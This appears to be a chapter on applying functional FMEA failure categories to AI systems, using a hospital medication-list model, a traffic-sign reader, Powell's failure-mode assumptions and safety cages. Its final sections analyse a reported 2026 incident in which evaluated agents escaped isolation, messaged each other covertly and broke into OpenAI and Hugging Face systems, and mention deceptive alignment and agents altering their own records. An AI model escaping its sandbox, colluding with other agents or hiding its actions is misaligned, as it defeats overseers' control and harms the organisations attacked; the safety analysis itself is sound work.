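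A separate standard, ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers this area. It concerns hazards that arise because the intended function or its implementation is inadequate for some conditions. For example, a camera with no fault may still miss a pedestrian against low sun. The camera's limits are the insufficiency, and the sun is the triggering condition. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, likewise argues that engineers need to examine functional weaknesses in the algorithms of such systems as well as potential failures.

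The same error can be classified differently under ISO 21448 and in a functional FMEA. Suppose the medication model misses a medicine that appears only in a badly scanned letter. Under ISO 21448 this is a performance insufficiency, since nothing has broken, but on the hospital's FMEA worksheet it is an ordinary failure because the draft departs from the function statement.

Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, the pharmacist overlooks the mistake and the model copies it into the draft. The draft matches the verified record, so the worksheet has no row for this error. The specification is inadequate because it requires the model to match the record but doesn't require anyone to question the dose.

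The hospital could add a requirement that the model flag any dose above a published maximum. This creates a new function with its own failure modes, such as a missing flag. The function could also do harm when it works as specified, since doctors who see many unnecessary flags may stop reading them. Adding a row for "function delivered as specified" at least makes the team think about such cases.

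### Whose intention counts for a general-purpose assistant

A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is harder to analyse. The automotive list includes "unintended function", which assumes that somebody had an intention. For an assistant there may be three: that of the user who asks the question, that of the deployer who offers the service, and that of the developer who trained the model. Suppose a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries:

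| Output | User | Pharmacy | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how much paracetamol an adult can safely take, when asked | Intended | Unintended, since it wants only delivery questions answered | Permitted |
| Recommends the pharmacy's own brand and hides that a cheaper one is identical | Unintended | Intended, since it gave that instruction | Depends on the developer's rules |
| Writes a convincing fake email from a bank, when asked | Intended | Unintended | Unintended |

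If the analyst judges the assistant by what the user intended, the third row contains no failure, because the assistant understood the request and wrote a good email on time. Yet the people who receive the email may lose their savings. If the analyst instead counts anything harmful as unintended, the category has no definite boundary, because a correct explanation of how locks work can help a burglar as well as someone who has lost a key.

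One reply is that developers already publish specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec generally ranks the company's own rules above a deployer's instructions, and a deployer's instructions above a user's requests. This ranking settles many conflicts. In the table, the pharmacy's deliveries-only restriction would override the user's question about paracetamol, and a rule against fraud would override the request for the email. An analyst can then define "unintended" as contrary to the specification and give every reviewer the same text to apply.

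How well this works depends on the wording of each rule. Reviewers can usually agree on whether an output breaks a ban on writing fake bank emails, but they will agree less often on whether an answer is "helpful" or "appropriate". A developer can measure agreement by having several reviewers judge the same outputs independently. Where they often disagree, the policy does not yet separate acceptable from unacceptable outputs, and the number of failures found will depend on who reviews them.

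A policy is also a partial specification, like the rule about pedestrians' height. Developers can use it to identify some bad outputs with confidence, but an output that complies with it can still be bad. For example, a false answer about a medicine may break no specific prohibition, and a permitted answer may help someone do harm. A developer who relies on the policy should therefore claim to have covered only violations of it, and should examine harm from compliant answers separately.

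There is a stronger reply when the deployment is narrow. The questions that EASA suggests aviation authorities ask about an AI system include what task it should support, what the limits of its operating domain are and what it should not be used for. The medication model may well be a general-purpose model underneath, but the hospital has given it one task with a verifiable answer. The hospital can write a specification for that task, even though nobody could write one for everything the model can do.

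The boundaries then have to hold in practice. A written instruction to discuss only medication lists doesn't remove the model's other abilities, and a doctor may ask it for something else. Software could check whether each request is in scope, but EASA notes that monitoring the limits of the domain is much harder for language and images than for simple tables of data. The National Academies add that a learned monitor will make errors of its own.

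The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what people can enter. If the doctor can enter only a patient number, and the software accepts only a list with fixed fields from the model, most off-topic requests become impossible. The ward notes still reach the model as free text, so a misleading sentence in them can affect the list. The model's developer can't use the hospital's function statement for the model in general, because other customers may be using the same model to answer questions from the public.

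## Filling in the worksheet for a model's outputs

After stating the function, the analyst goes through the generic categories one at a time and writes down what each would mean for each output. A medication list has many parts that can go wrong, so the traffic-sign reader that Campean and colleagues analysed is an easier first example. It has only two outputs and a time limit.

### The sign reader's outputs

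A camera films the road and passes each image to an AI module, which looks for speed-limit signs and reports to the cruise control. Campean and colleagues treat the camera and the module as a single box and consider only its outputs. One output is the speed limit, a label chosen from the limits that exist in the country. Another is the distance to the point where the limit begins, a number in metres. The module must also finish with one image before the camera delivers the next, so processing time matters too, although it is not strictly an output.

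The automotive handbook measures a failure in the same unit as the function. For example, a distance can be 40 metres too long, or a report half a second late. The handbook also assigns bad inputs to the previous function in the chain. If an analyst later separates the camera from the AI module, a blurred image that causes a misreading belongs on the camera's worksheet. The rule is harder to apply to a sharp image of a sign half covered in snow, because the camera has worked correctly but the module still receives an image of only part of the sign.

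For the speed limit, Campean and colleagues sort everything the reader can report by content and timing:

| Speed limit reported | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (no failure) | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

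Every cell in the grid has a failure category, but some have more than one. A correct limit that arrives late counts as "no function" if the delay is significant and as "intermittent function" if the system can compensate for it. The analyst therefore has to consider consequences while still naming the failure, which Campean and colleagues warn can bias the later judgement of effects. They would prefer the specification to grade delays in advance, so that a delay of a given length always gets the same name. Even then, the handbook's "delayed function" is a third candidate. It does not appear in the grid, although the case study treats processing time as the indicator of delayed and early function.

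### The claim to a complete list

Campean and colleagues list the failure modes of the speed limit and the distance separately, then combine the two lists into what they call "a complete list of function failure modes". They argue that this is correct because the two outputs fail independently, so the distance can be right even when the limit is wrong. If the failures were dependent, the analyst would have to account for the correlation.

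The list would be complete even without that assumption. Whenever the content of a report is faulty, the limit is wrong, the distance is wrong, or both are, so at least one entry applies. Independence matters later, when the analyst fills in effects and frequencies. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and an 80 sign stands 100 metres ahead. To slow from speed *v* to speed *w* over a distance *d*, the car needs a steady deceleration of (*v*² − *w*²)/2*d*:

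| Reader's report | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|
| 80 in 100 m (correct) | 1.4 m/s² |
| 50 in 100 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 80 in 50 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 50 in 50 m | 5.8 m/s² |

Either error alone roughly doubles the braking, and both together quadruple it, to a level that drivers behind will not expect on an open road. A worksheet with one row for a wrong limit and another for a wrong distance has no row for the combination.

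How often the limit and the distance are both wrong depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose the sign reader gets each one wrong at one sign in 100. If the errors are statistically independent, both occur together at one sign in 10,000. If they have a common cause, such as reading a sign on the exit road instead of the main road, both could occur together at up to one sign in 100. Even though the distance can be right when the limit is wrong, the two errors might still coincide often.

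### How wrong labels end up in one row

The categories work better for numbers than for labels. Campean and colleagues class an overestimated distance as exceeding function. But they put every wrong speed limit that arrives on time in the row for partial function, because they take degraded information to mean simply a wrong value.

The complaints that Campean and colleagues found about these systems show the problem with that row. Some cars brake harshly because the sign reader has detected too low a limit, and others break the speed limit because it has missed a sign. The missed sign goes under "no function". But misreading a 50 sign as 80 can have the same effect as missing it, since a car already doing 80 carries on at 80 either way. The categories still separate these two failures, and they group the misreading with its opposite, 80 read as 50.

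An analyst could recover the direction of the error here by treating the speed limit as a number. Reading 50 as 80 would then be exceeding function, and reading 80 as 50 would be partial function. This works because speed limits have an order. It wouldn't work for the names of medicines, since reading "warfarin" as "apixaban" is neither too high nor too low.

Campean and colleagues' argument for adding "early function" also supports using finer rows. The new category prompts engineers and makes their coding more consistent, but it doesn't make the grid more complete, because every early report already had a place in it. Separate rows for "limit too low" and "limit too high" would have the same advantages.

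They conclude that the categories "have worked well", based on one case study of their own, which they describe as a preliminary validation. They did not ask separate teams to code the same failures, so the gain in consistency is plausible but unmeasured. They also leave the effects for a later step, in which the merged row would need two opposite entries.

### A worksheet for 10,000 medication lists

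The hospital can analyse its medication-list model in the same way. Real hospitals are already trying similar tools. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, for example, evaluates one built into the electronic records of a Dutch academic hospital. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the hospital compares 10,000 drafts with the pharmacist's verified records and finds 200 faulty ones. The software times out after 30 seconds, so a late draft counts as no draft. When a finished draft is wrong, the hospital repeats the request once to see whether the new draft is right. The team scores severity from 1 to 10 according to the worst credible effect.

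| Failure mode | Faulty drafts | Effect | Severity | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft (loss of function) | 4 | Doctor writes the list by hand, and the patient leaves later | 3 | Software alerts the doctor |
| Draft cut short (partial function) | 10 | Medicines are missing from the end of the list | 9 | Software looks for a closing line |
| Draft differs between repeated runs (intermittent function) | 6 | Patient's doctor receives a wrong list | 9 | Software requests two drafts and compares them |
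| Erroneous content (erroneous output) | 180 | Patient's doctor receives a wrong list | 9 | Hospital doctor checks the draft |

The last row contains 180 of the 200 faults, or 90%. One of those drafts might tell a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day instead of every week, which can be fatal. Another might leave out apixaban and raise the patient's risk of a stroke, and a third might list a vitamin tablet twice and do no harm. "Patient's doctor receives a wrong list" describes all three. The severity of 9 fits the methotrexate error but greatly overstates the vitamin error.

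The single severity score also affects which failures the team deals with first. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, in which analysts score a failure's severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Suppose the team gives erroneous content 6 for occurrence and 7 for detection. If it scores severity by the worst error in the row, a 9, the risk priority number is 9 × 6 × 7 = 378. If it uses the mildest error, a 2, the number is 84. Neither number describes a particular error, because the occurrence score covers every error in the row, while the severity score fits only the worst or the mildest.

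Detection varies within the row as well. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that reviewers under time pressure may accept text that is fluent but wrong, and that omissions are harder to notice than visible errors. A hospital doctor reading the draft may spot an absurd dose at once, but to notice that apixaban is missing, the doctor has to remember that the patient takes it. The review recommends checking medicines and doses specifically, but acknowledges that the evidence it examined does not show whether its proposed measures reduce harm.

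The other three rows are much easier to handle because software can check whether a draft exists, is finished and agrees with a second draft without any knowledge of medicine. Developers have good reason to start there. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, which evaluates models that edit hospital admission notes, tests the structure and stability of their output before experts review the content, because expert review takes far more effort. In the invented example, though, eliminating every fault in those three rows would only reduce the failure rate from 2% to 1.8%.

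Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They tested an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, on synthetic audit documents. Across 220 runs, automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings, which Boston and colleagues sorted by severity levels adapted from FMEA. One monitor, which checks the information the agent extracts from documents, produced 10,057 of them, or 96%. All of these had "marginal" severity and arose because the agent was applying an invoice template to every document, whatever its type.

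Boston and colleagues also planted errors in 100 of the 120 sets of documents, but the monitors' findings were no different for those sets than for the clean ones, because there were so many template errors that they hid the planted ones. Boston and colleagues had assigned each monitor a severity in advance, and every finding took the severity of the monitor that raised it. So 220 of the 243 findings rated "critical" came from the simulator counting hidden computer files as missing documents, a harmless quirk of the test set-up.

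The sorting did save work by reducing the findings people had to investigate from 10,453 to 243, and the pile of identical findings led them to a real defect. Boston and colleagues deliberately used an agent with known faults, so a more mature system might behave differently. In the hospital, too, the team can at least use the long row to decide where to look next. But no single defect like the invoice template explains the 180 drafts, so the team will have to read them.

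### Where an omitted medicine belongs

The hospital's counts also depend on how the team codes each fault. Suppose a patient takes eight medicines and the draft lists seven of them correctly but leaves out apixaban. Depending on the level at which the analyst states the function, this omission can go in any of three categories:

| Level | Function | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medicine | List apixaban with its dose, route and frequency | Loss of function | The draft contains nothing about apixaban |
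| The list | List each current medicine | Partial function | The draft delivers seven of the eight entries |
| The information | Tell the patient's doctor what the patient takes | Erroneous output | The draft implies that the patient takes no apixaban |

All three are correct at their own level, as both descriptions of the blocked sea chest were. An FMEA can use several levels at once. For example, the missing entry for apixaban causes the incomplete list, which causes the false impression. Problems arise when a team adds up faults from different levels, or when two hospitals compare totals without checking how each coded its omissions.

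The counts above apply loss and partial function to the draft as a whole. "Loss" means that no draft came, and "partial function" means that the draft broke off before the end. A finished draft that lacks a medicine counts as erroneous. This rule is practical because software can recognise an absent or unfinished draft without the verified record, which it needs to recognise a missing medicine. The disadvantage is that the rule adds drafts to the erroneous row, which is already the longest. If omissions are the only errors in *k* of the 180 erroneous drafts, a team that applied the categories to the medicine list instead would report 10 + *k* partial failures and 180 − *k* erroneous drafts for the same model.

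The number of failures in the intermittent row depends on how many times the team repeats each request. Suppose the model makes the same mistake on 80% of attempts at a record. If the hospital repeats the request once, there is an 80% chance that the mistake recurs and the team files it under erroneous content. If it repeats the request ten times, the chance that the mistake recurs every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the team will usually file it as intermittent. A hospital that repeats requests more will therefore report more intermittent failures, even if its model is no less stable.

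Teams also need to decide whether to count faulty drafts or individual errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* scores chatbots' answers to patients' questions about scans and divides the errors into omissions, misinterpretations and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source). For one model, GPT-4o mini, the failure rate was 16.1% but the errors came to 20.0%, presumably because some answers contained more than one. Counting omissions separately showed a large difference between models on questions about diagnostic confidence, where GPT-4o mini left something out in 30.2% of answers and another model, Grok, in 0.2%. Under the hospital's rule, those omissions would go in the same row as every other kind of wrong content.

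Two classifications can use similar names for different failures. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the problems people have when building or using systems of several cooperating language models. Output problems make up 3.1% of the total and come in three types: incomplete responses, inaccurate output and inconsistent output. These names resemble those of the hospital's last three rows. "Inconsistent" has the same meaning in both, different outputs under the same conditions, but "inaccurate" here refers to stray symbols and formatting noise. A neatly formatted list with the wrong dose, the kind of failure that fills the hospital's longest row, has no obvious place among the three types.

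### Published analyses of language models and agents

Some recent analyses avoid the crowded row by not using generic categories. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that groups failures by where they originate, such as data, models, tools, human organisation or attackers. This helps engineers choose a repair, because a changed database and an overconfident model need different ones. But it also mixes levels, because the failures it covers include both mislabelled training data, which the hospital would enter as a cause, and hallucination, which the hospital would enter as a failure mode. Grouping by origin also requires the analyst to know why the model failed, which they cannot tell from a wrong medication list alone.

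*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an FMEA row for an advanced AI system. The item is the method developers use to align the system with their intentions, and the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning the system only appears to share those intentions. The suggested cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. An analyst working through "no function, partial function, degraded function" would be unlikely to arrive at this row without already knowing about deceptive alignment. The row is much more specific than "erroneous output", but it is only one example and does not show what other rows the worksheet would need.

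Specific rows don't solve the problem of severity either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) groups the failures of AI agents under five aspects of trust and rates the severity of examples, but warns that the ratings are its authors' unvalidated judgements. Where the consequences depend heavily on how people use the agent, the rating is for a typical high-stakes situation. The hospital made a similar choice when it scored a whole row by its worst credible effect. The ratings also include how easily people could detect the failure before it does harm, which an ordinary FMEA scores separately. A team that used such a rating as the severity score in a risk priority number would therefore count detection twice.

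*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses generic rows, but they are STPA's four types of unsafe control action rather than FMEA's failure modes. In its tool, a language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the structure of controllers. Conventional software then creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and type. A system with three controllers that each issue four commands would have 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 slots. The language model has to fill every slot with a concrete unsafe action or a justification for "not applicable", so it can't silently skip a type.

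This improves on asking a language model for a list of hazards, which might leave out timing. But the software guarantees only that each slot has an entry, and each slot holds just one unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas listed three for the autobrake under "provided" alone. Any one of them would fill that slot, and the software would accept the analysis without the other two.

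## Testing whether a category says enough to act on

Software can confirm that every slot on a worksheet has an entry, but a reviewer has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use. Suppose the hospital's model turns a dose of 0.5 mg into 5 mg. The analyst could record this as "erroneous output" or as "lists a drug at ten times the recorded dose". Both descriptions are accurate, and a reviewer can compare them with four tests:

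| Test | Question | "Erroneous output" | "Lists a drug at ten times the recorded dose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Which outcomes fall outside the row? | Correct drafts, and the few faults with rows of their own | Every other error, such as a missing drug |
| Severity | Do all failures in the row have the same effect, and is it equally serious? | No | The effect is the same (too high a dose), but some cases are far more serious |
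| Testing | Can a tester work out from the row where to look for the failure? | No | Yes, in records with doses that are easy to misread |
| Safeguard | Does one safeguard work against everything in the row? | Only a full independent check of the list | Nearly, with a simple dose check |

The exclusion test identifies nearly empty descriptions such as "erroneous output", which will fit almost any mistake the model makes next month.

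The more specific row doesn't fully pass the severity test. Ten times the right dose of methotrexate can kill a patient, while ten times the right dose of vitamin B12 will probably do no harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another way to group errors by severity, by singling out those large enough to break a safety threshold. In its example, a lane-keeping system makes an error so large that the car leaves its lane. This method works for distances and doses but not for drug names, because an error in a name can't be measured as an amount.

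The testing test makes the biggest practical difference when a failure is rare. Suppose the model makes a tenfold error in one draft in 20,000, always by losing the decimal point in a dose below 1 mg, and 2% of records contain such a dose. A tester given only the category "erroneous output" might check 10,000 ordinary drafts and would have a 61% chance of seeing no tenfold error. A tester looking for lost decimal points could check 2,000 records with doses below 1 mg. The error occurs in one in 400 of those records, so the chance of missing it is less than 1%.

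For the safeguard test, suppose the hospital installs software that blocks a draft if any dose is more than twice the largest dose of that drug in the patient's prescriptions. A reviewer tests the row by looking for a tenfold error that would get through. If a patient's dose of prednisolone, a steroid, has come down from 50 mg a day to 5 mg, a draft that lists 50 mg gets through because it matches an old prescription. If a drug appears only in a letter from another clinic, the software has no prescription to compare the dose with. Each case needs its own safeguard and therefore its own row.

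The same software also blocks most threefold and fivefold errors, so the analyst could widen the row from "ten times" to "lists more than twice the largest prescribed dose" without leaving anything unprotected.

### Letting the safeguard set the level of detail

The dose check suggests that, in general, a row can stay as abstract as the safeguard that deals with it. Analysts split rows mainly to decide what to do about the failures in them, and splitting a row doesn't change that decision if one safeguard works against every failure in it. But if some failure gets past the safeguard, the analyst has to split the row, because otherwise the worksheet will show that failure as dealt with.

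On this view, the safeguard test matters more than the other three. A row that excludes almost nothing is acceptable if the safeguard works against any failure. Mixed severities matter less if none of the failures can reach the patient, although the worst one still determines how reliable the safeguard has to be. Testers can also concentrate on the safeguard, which is often much simpler than the model.

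The rule must also require that the safeguard leave the system able to do its job. Otherwise, ignoring the model would always count as a safeguard, because it works against every wrong output. The hospital could have a pharmacist write each list from scratch, but then it would have no use for the model.

This is a proposal rather than established practice. The best precedent for it comes from engineers who build reliable systems out of unreliable computers.

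### Powell's assumptions about how computers fail

A designer can protect a system against computer failures by running several computers in parallel. The number needed depends on how the computers fail. If a failed computer stops, one other is enough to carry on. If it may keep sending wrong values, the others need a way to detect and overrule it.

David Powell, a researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, analysed this choice in "Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage" (1992). Freiling and Armknecht list the paper's central ideas in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*. Powell stated precise assumptions about how a component may fail, in both the timing and the value of its outputs. He then ordered them by which ones imply which others, and introduced the idea of assumption coverage.

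The assumptions run from strict to permissive. A computer that fails only by stopping also satisfies the assumption "fails only by leaving out outputs", and any computer satisfies "may fail in any way". This last assumption, called arbitrary failure, excludes nothing, and the category "erroneous output" is nearly as permissive.

The coverage of an assumption is the probability that it holds when a component fails. If computers stop in 99 failures out of 100 and send wrong values in the other, the assumption that they only stop has a coverage of 0.99. The assumption that a component may fail in any way has a coverage of 1, because no failure can contradict it. In the invented counts for the hospital, software without the verified record could recognise only 20 of the 200 faulty drafts, so the assumption that the model fails recognisably would have a coverage of 0.1.

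Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a later lecture, shows how coverage limits what a proof can establish. Suppose engineers have proved that a system works if assumption *A* is true. Then:

Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given *A*) × Pr(*A*) + *ε*

The proof makes the first factor 1. The term *ε* is the chance that *A* is false and the system works anyway, which the designer can't rely on. So the proof justifies no more confidence in the system than the engineers have in *A*.

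A permissive assumption is safer in this respect, but it costs more computers:

| Assumption about a failed computer | Computers needed to tolerate one failure | Computers needed to tolerate *k* failures |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 2 | *k* + 1 |
| It may do anything, but cannot alter another computer's message undetected | 3 | – |
| It may do anything | 4 | 3*k* + 1 |

The fourth computer is there because a faulty one can send different values to the others. Suppose computer A receives "open" from B, while C reports that B sent it "closed". With only three computers, A can't tell whether B sent two different messages or C changed the one it received. A report from a fourth computer breaks the tie. Authentication also removes the ambiguity, because C can no longer change B's message without A noticing. GUARDS, a design for space, railway and nuclear systems that Powell worked on, came in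 all three sizes.

In *Fault Tolerant Adaptive Parallel and Distributed Simulation through Functional Replication* (2018), 21 copies of a simulated object tolerate 20 crashes but only 10 arbitrary failures, since tolerating *k* arbitrary failures takes 2*k* + 1 copies. Powell's formula would allow only 6 arbitrary failures among 21 copies. The two results are compatible because a majority vote is enough when all the working copies start from the same inputs. Powell's formula requires more copies because it covers computers that first have to agree on what their inputs were.

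More permissive assumptions don't always produce more reliable systems, since extra computers are also extra things that can fail. In Powell's example, each computer fails on average once in five years, and the mission lasts ten hours. From those figures, the probabilities that the whole system fails during the mission are approximately:

| Share of failures in which the computer stops | Two computers, designed for stopping | Four computers, designed for any failure |
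|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9994 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9999 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The cheaper design is better only if computers stop in more than about 99.94% of failures. Below that, adding a third computer to the cheaper design makes system failure more likely, because any of the three can send a wrong value that the design can't handle. At a coverage of 0.99, the probability of system failure rises from 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁶.

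Designers may also be too optimistic about coverage. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, warns that they dismiss failure modes as "not credible" when those failures can happen far more often than the requirements allow. A designer without good evidence for a coverage figure like 0.9999 should therefore prefer the permissive assumption.

Powell's work supports the proposed rule because the category "may do anything" is vacuous but still useful here. An engineer learns nothing about computers from it, but can prove that the four-computer design tolerates everything in it. The proof establishes that the developer has dealt with every item on the list, a premise that safety cases usually lack when they use "erroneous output".

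The proof still depends on the factual assumption that no more than one of the four computers fails at a time. A designer can avoid assuming anything about how a computer fails, but must still assume a limit on how many fail together. *Boosting Byzantine Protocols in Large Sparse Networks with High System Assumption Coverage* (2022) extends coverage to this kind of assumption, using the probability that at most a given number of machines are faulty.

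### Safeguards that work for any output

An AI developer can sometimes get the same benefit without extra copies by using what ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) calls a safety cage. (ECSS is a joint standards effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry.) A safety cage is a set of rules, enforced by software or hardware outside the model, that can either prevent a change or force one to keep the system away from catastrophic states.

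ECSS recommends an FMEA before the designer builds the cage. In one of its examples, a model controls the pressure in a spacecraft's propulsion pipes, and the cage blocks any command that would raise the pressure above the pipes' limit. The sample FMEA worksheet in ECSS lists the function "calculate pressure" with generic failure modes that include "not performed", "performed wrongly" and "performed with wrong timing".

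For the danger of a burst pipe, "performed wrongly" is specific enough. The model may have received unfamiliar data or a faulty sensor reading, and its answer may be slightly or wildly wrong, but the cage blocks every command above the limit. Engineers can test the cage by sending it excessive values, without knowing which errors the model tends to make.

The same row may not be specific enough for other dangers. If too little pressure could starve the engine, an upper limit won't help, and the analyst needs either a lower limit or a separate row. Blocking a command also has to be safe when it happens. ECSS warns that a system may pass through other unsafe states while moving from an unsafe state to a safe one.

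ECSS's Moon lander example is harder. A model estimates the distance to the surface so that the lander can fire its boosters at the right time. Firing too late crashes the lander, whereas firing too early mostly wastes fuel. No fixed limit on the estimate would help, because an estimate of 500 metres can be right at one moment and disastrous ten seconds later.

One safeguard ECSS suggests is running a conventional algorithm alongside the model and comparing their estimates. If they disagree, a rule determines which one to trust, based partly on whether the incoming data resemble the data used to develop the model. The category "wrong distance" is specific enough to justify this comparison. But to decide which way to err when the estimates disagree, the designer also needs to know that firing late is much worse than firing early. ECSS accordingly treats late and early firing as separate failures.

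These are worked examples, not measured results. ECSS acknowledges that a cage that is too tight prevents the model from doing useful work, while one that is too loose lets dangerous outputs through. It also advises designers to keep machine learning out of the cage: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML".

### Where "any wrong output" is not enough

A pressure limit works because engineers can measure the quantity that causes the damage. In the hospital, the model's text leads to harm through the decisions of people who read it, so no instrument can measure whether a letter will mislead a doctor. Software can catch an excessive dose, but a letter that wrongly tells a patient to stop taking apixaban looks like an ordinary letter.

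The main safeguard is then the hospital doctor who signs the draft, who is more likely to notice an absurd dose than a missing drug. "Erroneous output" therefore fails the safeguard test, and the analyst has to split it at least into errors visible on the page and errors that a reader can find only by checking the record.

Generic failure categories are also harder to act on when an agent has wide permissions. If an agent can only submit a list with fixed fields, software can reject everything else. But an agent that can also delete files, send emails and run programs uses the same commands for harmful actions as for useful ones. A limit on deletions, for example, has to let the agent tidy folders while protecting the company's records, so the engineer designing it needs FMEA rows that specify which deletions are dangerous.

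Extra copies of the same model don't solve the problem either. Suppose a model gets 2% of medication lists wrong. If four copies failed independently, two or more would be wrong together on only about 0.23% of lists. Four identical copies that process the same record in the same way are all wrong on the same 2%, so voting among them corrects no errors. ECSS recommends against using one machine learning component to compensate for another for this reason.

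Engineers learned the same lesson from conventional software when Europe's Ariane 5 rocket crashed on its first flight in 1996. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) recounts that the inquiry blamed a software fault in the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's movement. A contributor to the online discussion *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract* blamed a general policy of shutting down any unit whose software raised an exception, or error signal. The policy apparently rested on the assumption that the software was perfect, so an exception had to mean broken hardware. But the rocket had two units running identical software, so a bug that shut down one could also shut down the other.

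The safeguard listed for "any exception" worked only for hardware faults, which usually affect one unit at a time, although it looked adequate for the whole row. A reviewer could have found the gap by asking for an exception that shutting down would not fix. The forum post is one engineer's opinion rather than the inquiry's finding, but its reasoning applies to any safeguard that depends on a spare.

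### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The best test of the proposed rule is an incident during an OpenAI safety evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

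In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

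Suppose an analyst had written a functional FMEA of these agents in advance. The function might be "exploit the specified weakness in the target software, within the test environment". The generic category "unintended function" covers everything that went wrong in July, so the worksheet would have been complete. But it would have given OpenAI's staff very little to work with:

| Row | What it would lead someone to test | What it would lead someone to block |
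|---|---|---|
| Unintended function | Nothing in particular | Whatever the existing isolation already blocks |
| An agent with an unsolvable task looks for help outside the test environment | How often agents try to leave when a task has no solution | The rest of the run, after the first attempt |
| Agents that should work alone cooperate | Whether agents that run at the same time leave messages for each other | Any shared space where one agent can read what another has written |
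| An agent alters the record of its own work | Whether the agent's record matches an independent log | Access to the logs |

"Unintended function" also fails the severity test, because it would put an agent that copies an answer from a public website in the same row as one that breaks into another company's systems.

The row about unsolvable tasks would have been especially relevant. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. After the incident, OpenAI created a test that it did not have in July and that a model can fail. It measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such an evaluation. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI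 uses in its products.

Although rows like these are easy to write with hindsight, OpenAI had some of the necessary information two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent that needed internet access to complete its task tried to get around the restriction. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

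A better worksheet might not have prevented this. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication was. A specific row with a high severity score might have given on-call staff a reason to stop the run in June, but only if they had the worksheet and followed it.

The two investigations also disagree about the cause. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Hiding the answers better would help much more if OpenAI is right than if METR is. Reliable isolation works for any output, so it would have stopped the attack in either case.

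The incident is also the best objection to letting the safeguard set the level of detail. OpenAI already had controls meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and the use of prohibited destinations, regardless of what the agents did or why. An analyst who followed the proposed rule could have pointed to this isolation and never split "unintended function" into the more specific rows.

The objection is partly right. The analyst would have judged the isolation by its purpose, but the safeguard test requires evidence that a safeguard works against every failure in the row, which here includes attacks on the isolation itself. A pressure-control model can only send the cage a number, and no number will disable a well-made limiter. But OpenAI's agents could run programs, and OpenAI was testing how well they could defeat software protections like those that isolated them.

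The rule should therefore let a row stay as abstract as its safeguard only if there is evidence that nothing the model can do will disable the safeguard. Otherwise the analyst has to treat the safeguard as an item with its own function and failure modes. For a pressure limiter, that adds a few familiar rows, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that reads too low. For the isolation of agents that write and run programs, nobody can list all the rows in advance, and these agents used previously unknown weaknesses.

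OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and is adding independent layers of protection. If two layers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. With 1,200 agents making one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. The agents in July also passed on what they found to the others.

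## Making the categories specific without losing completeness

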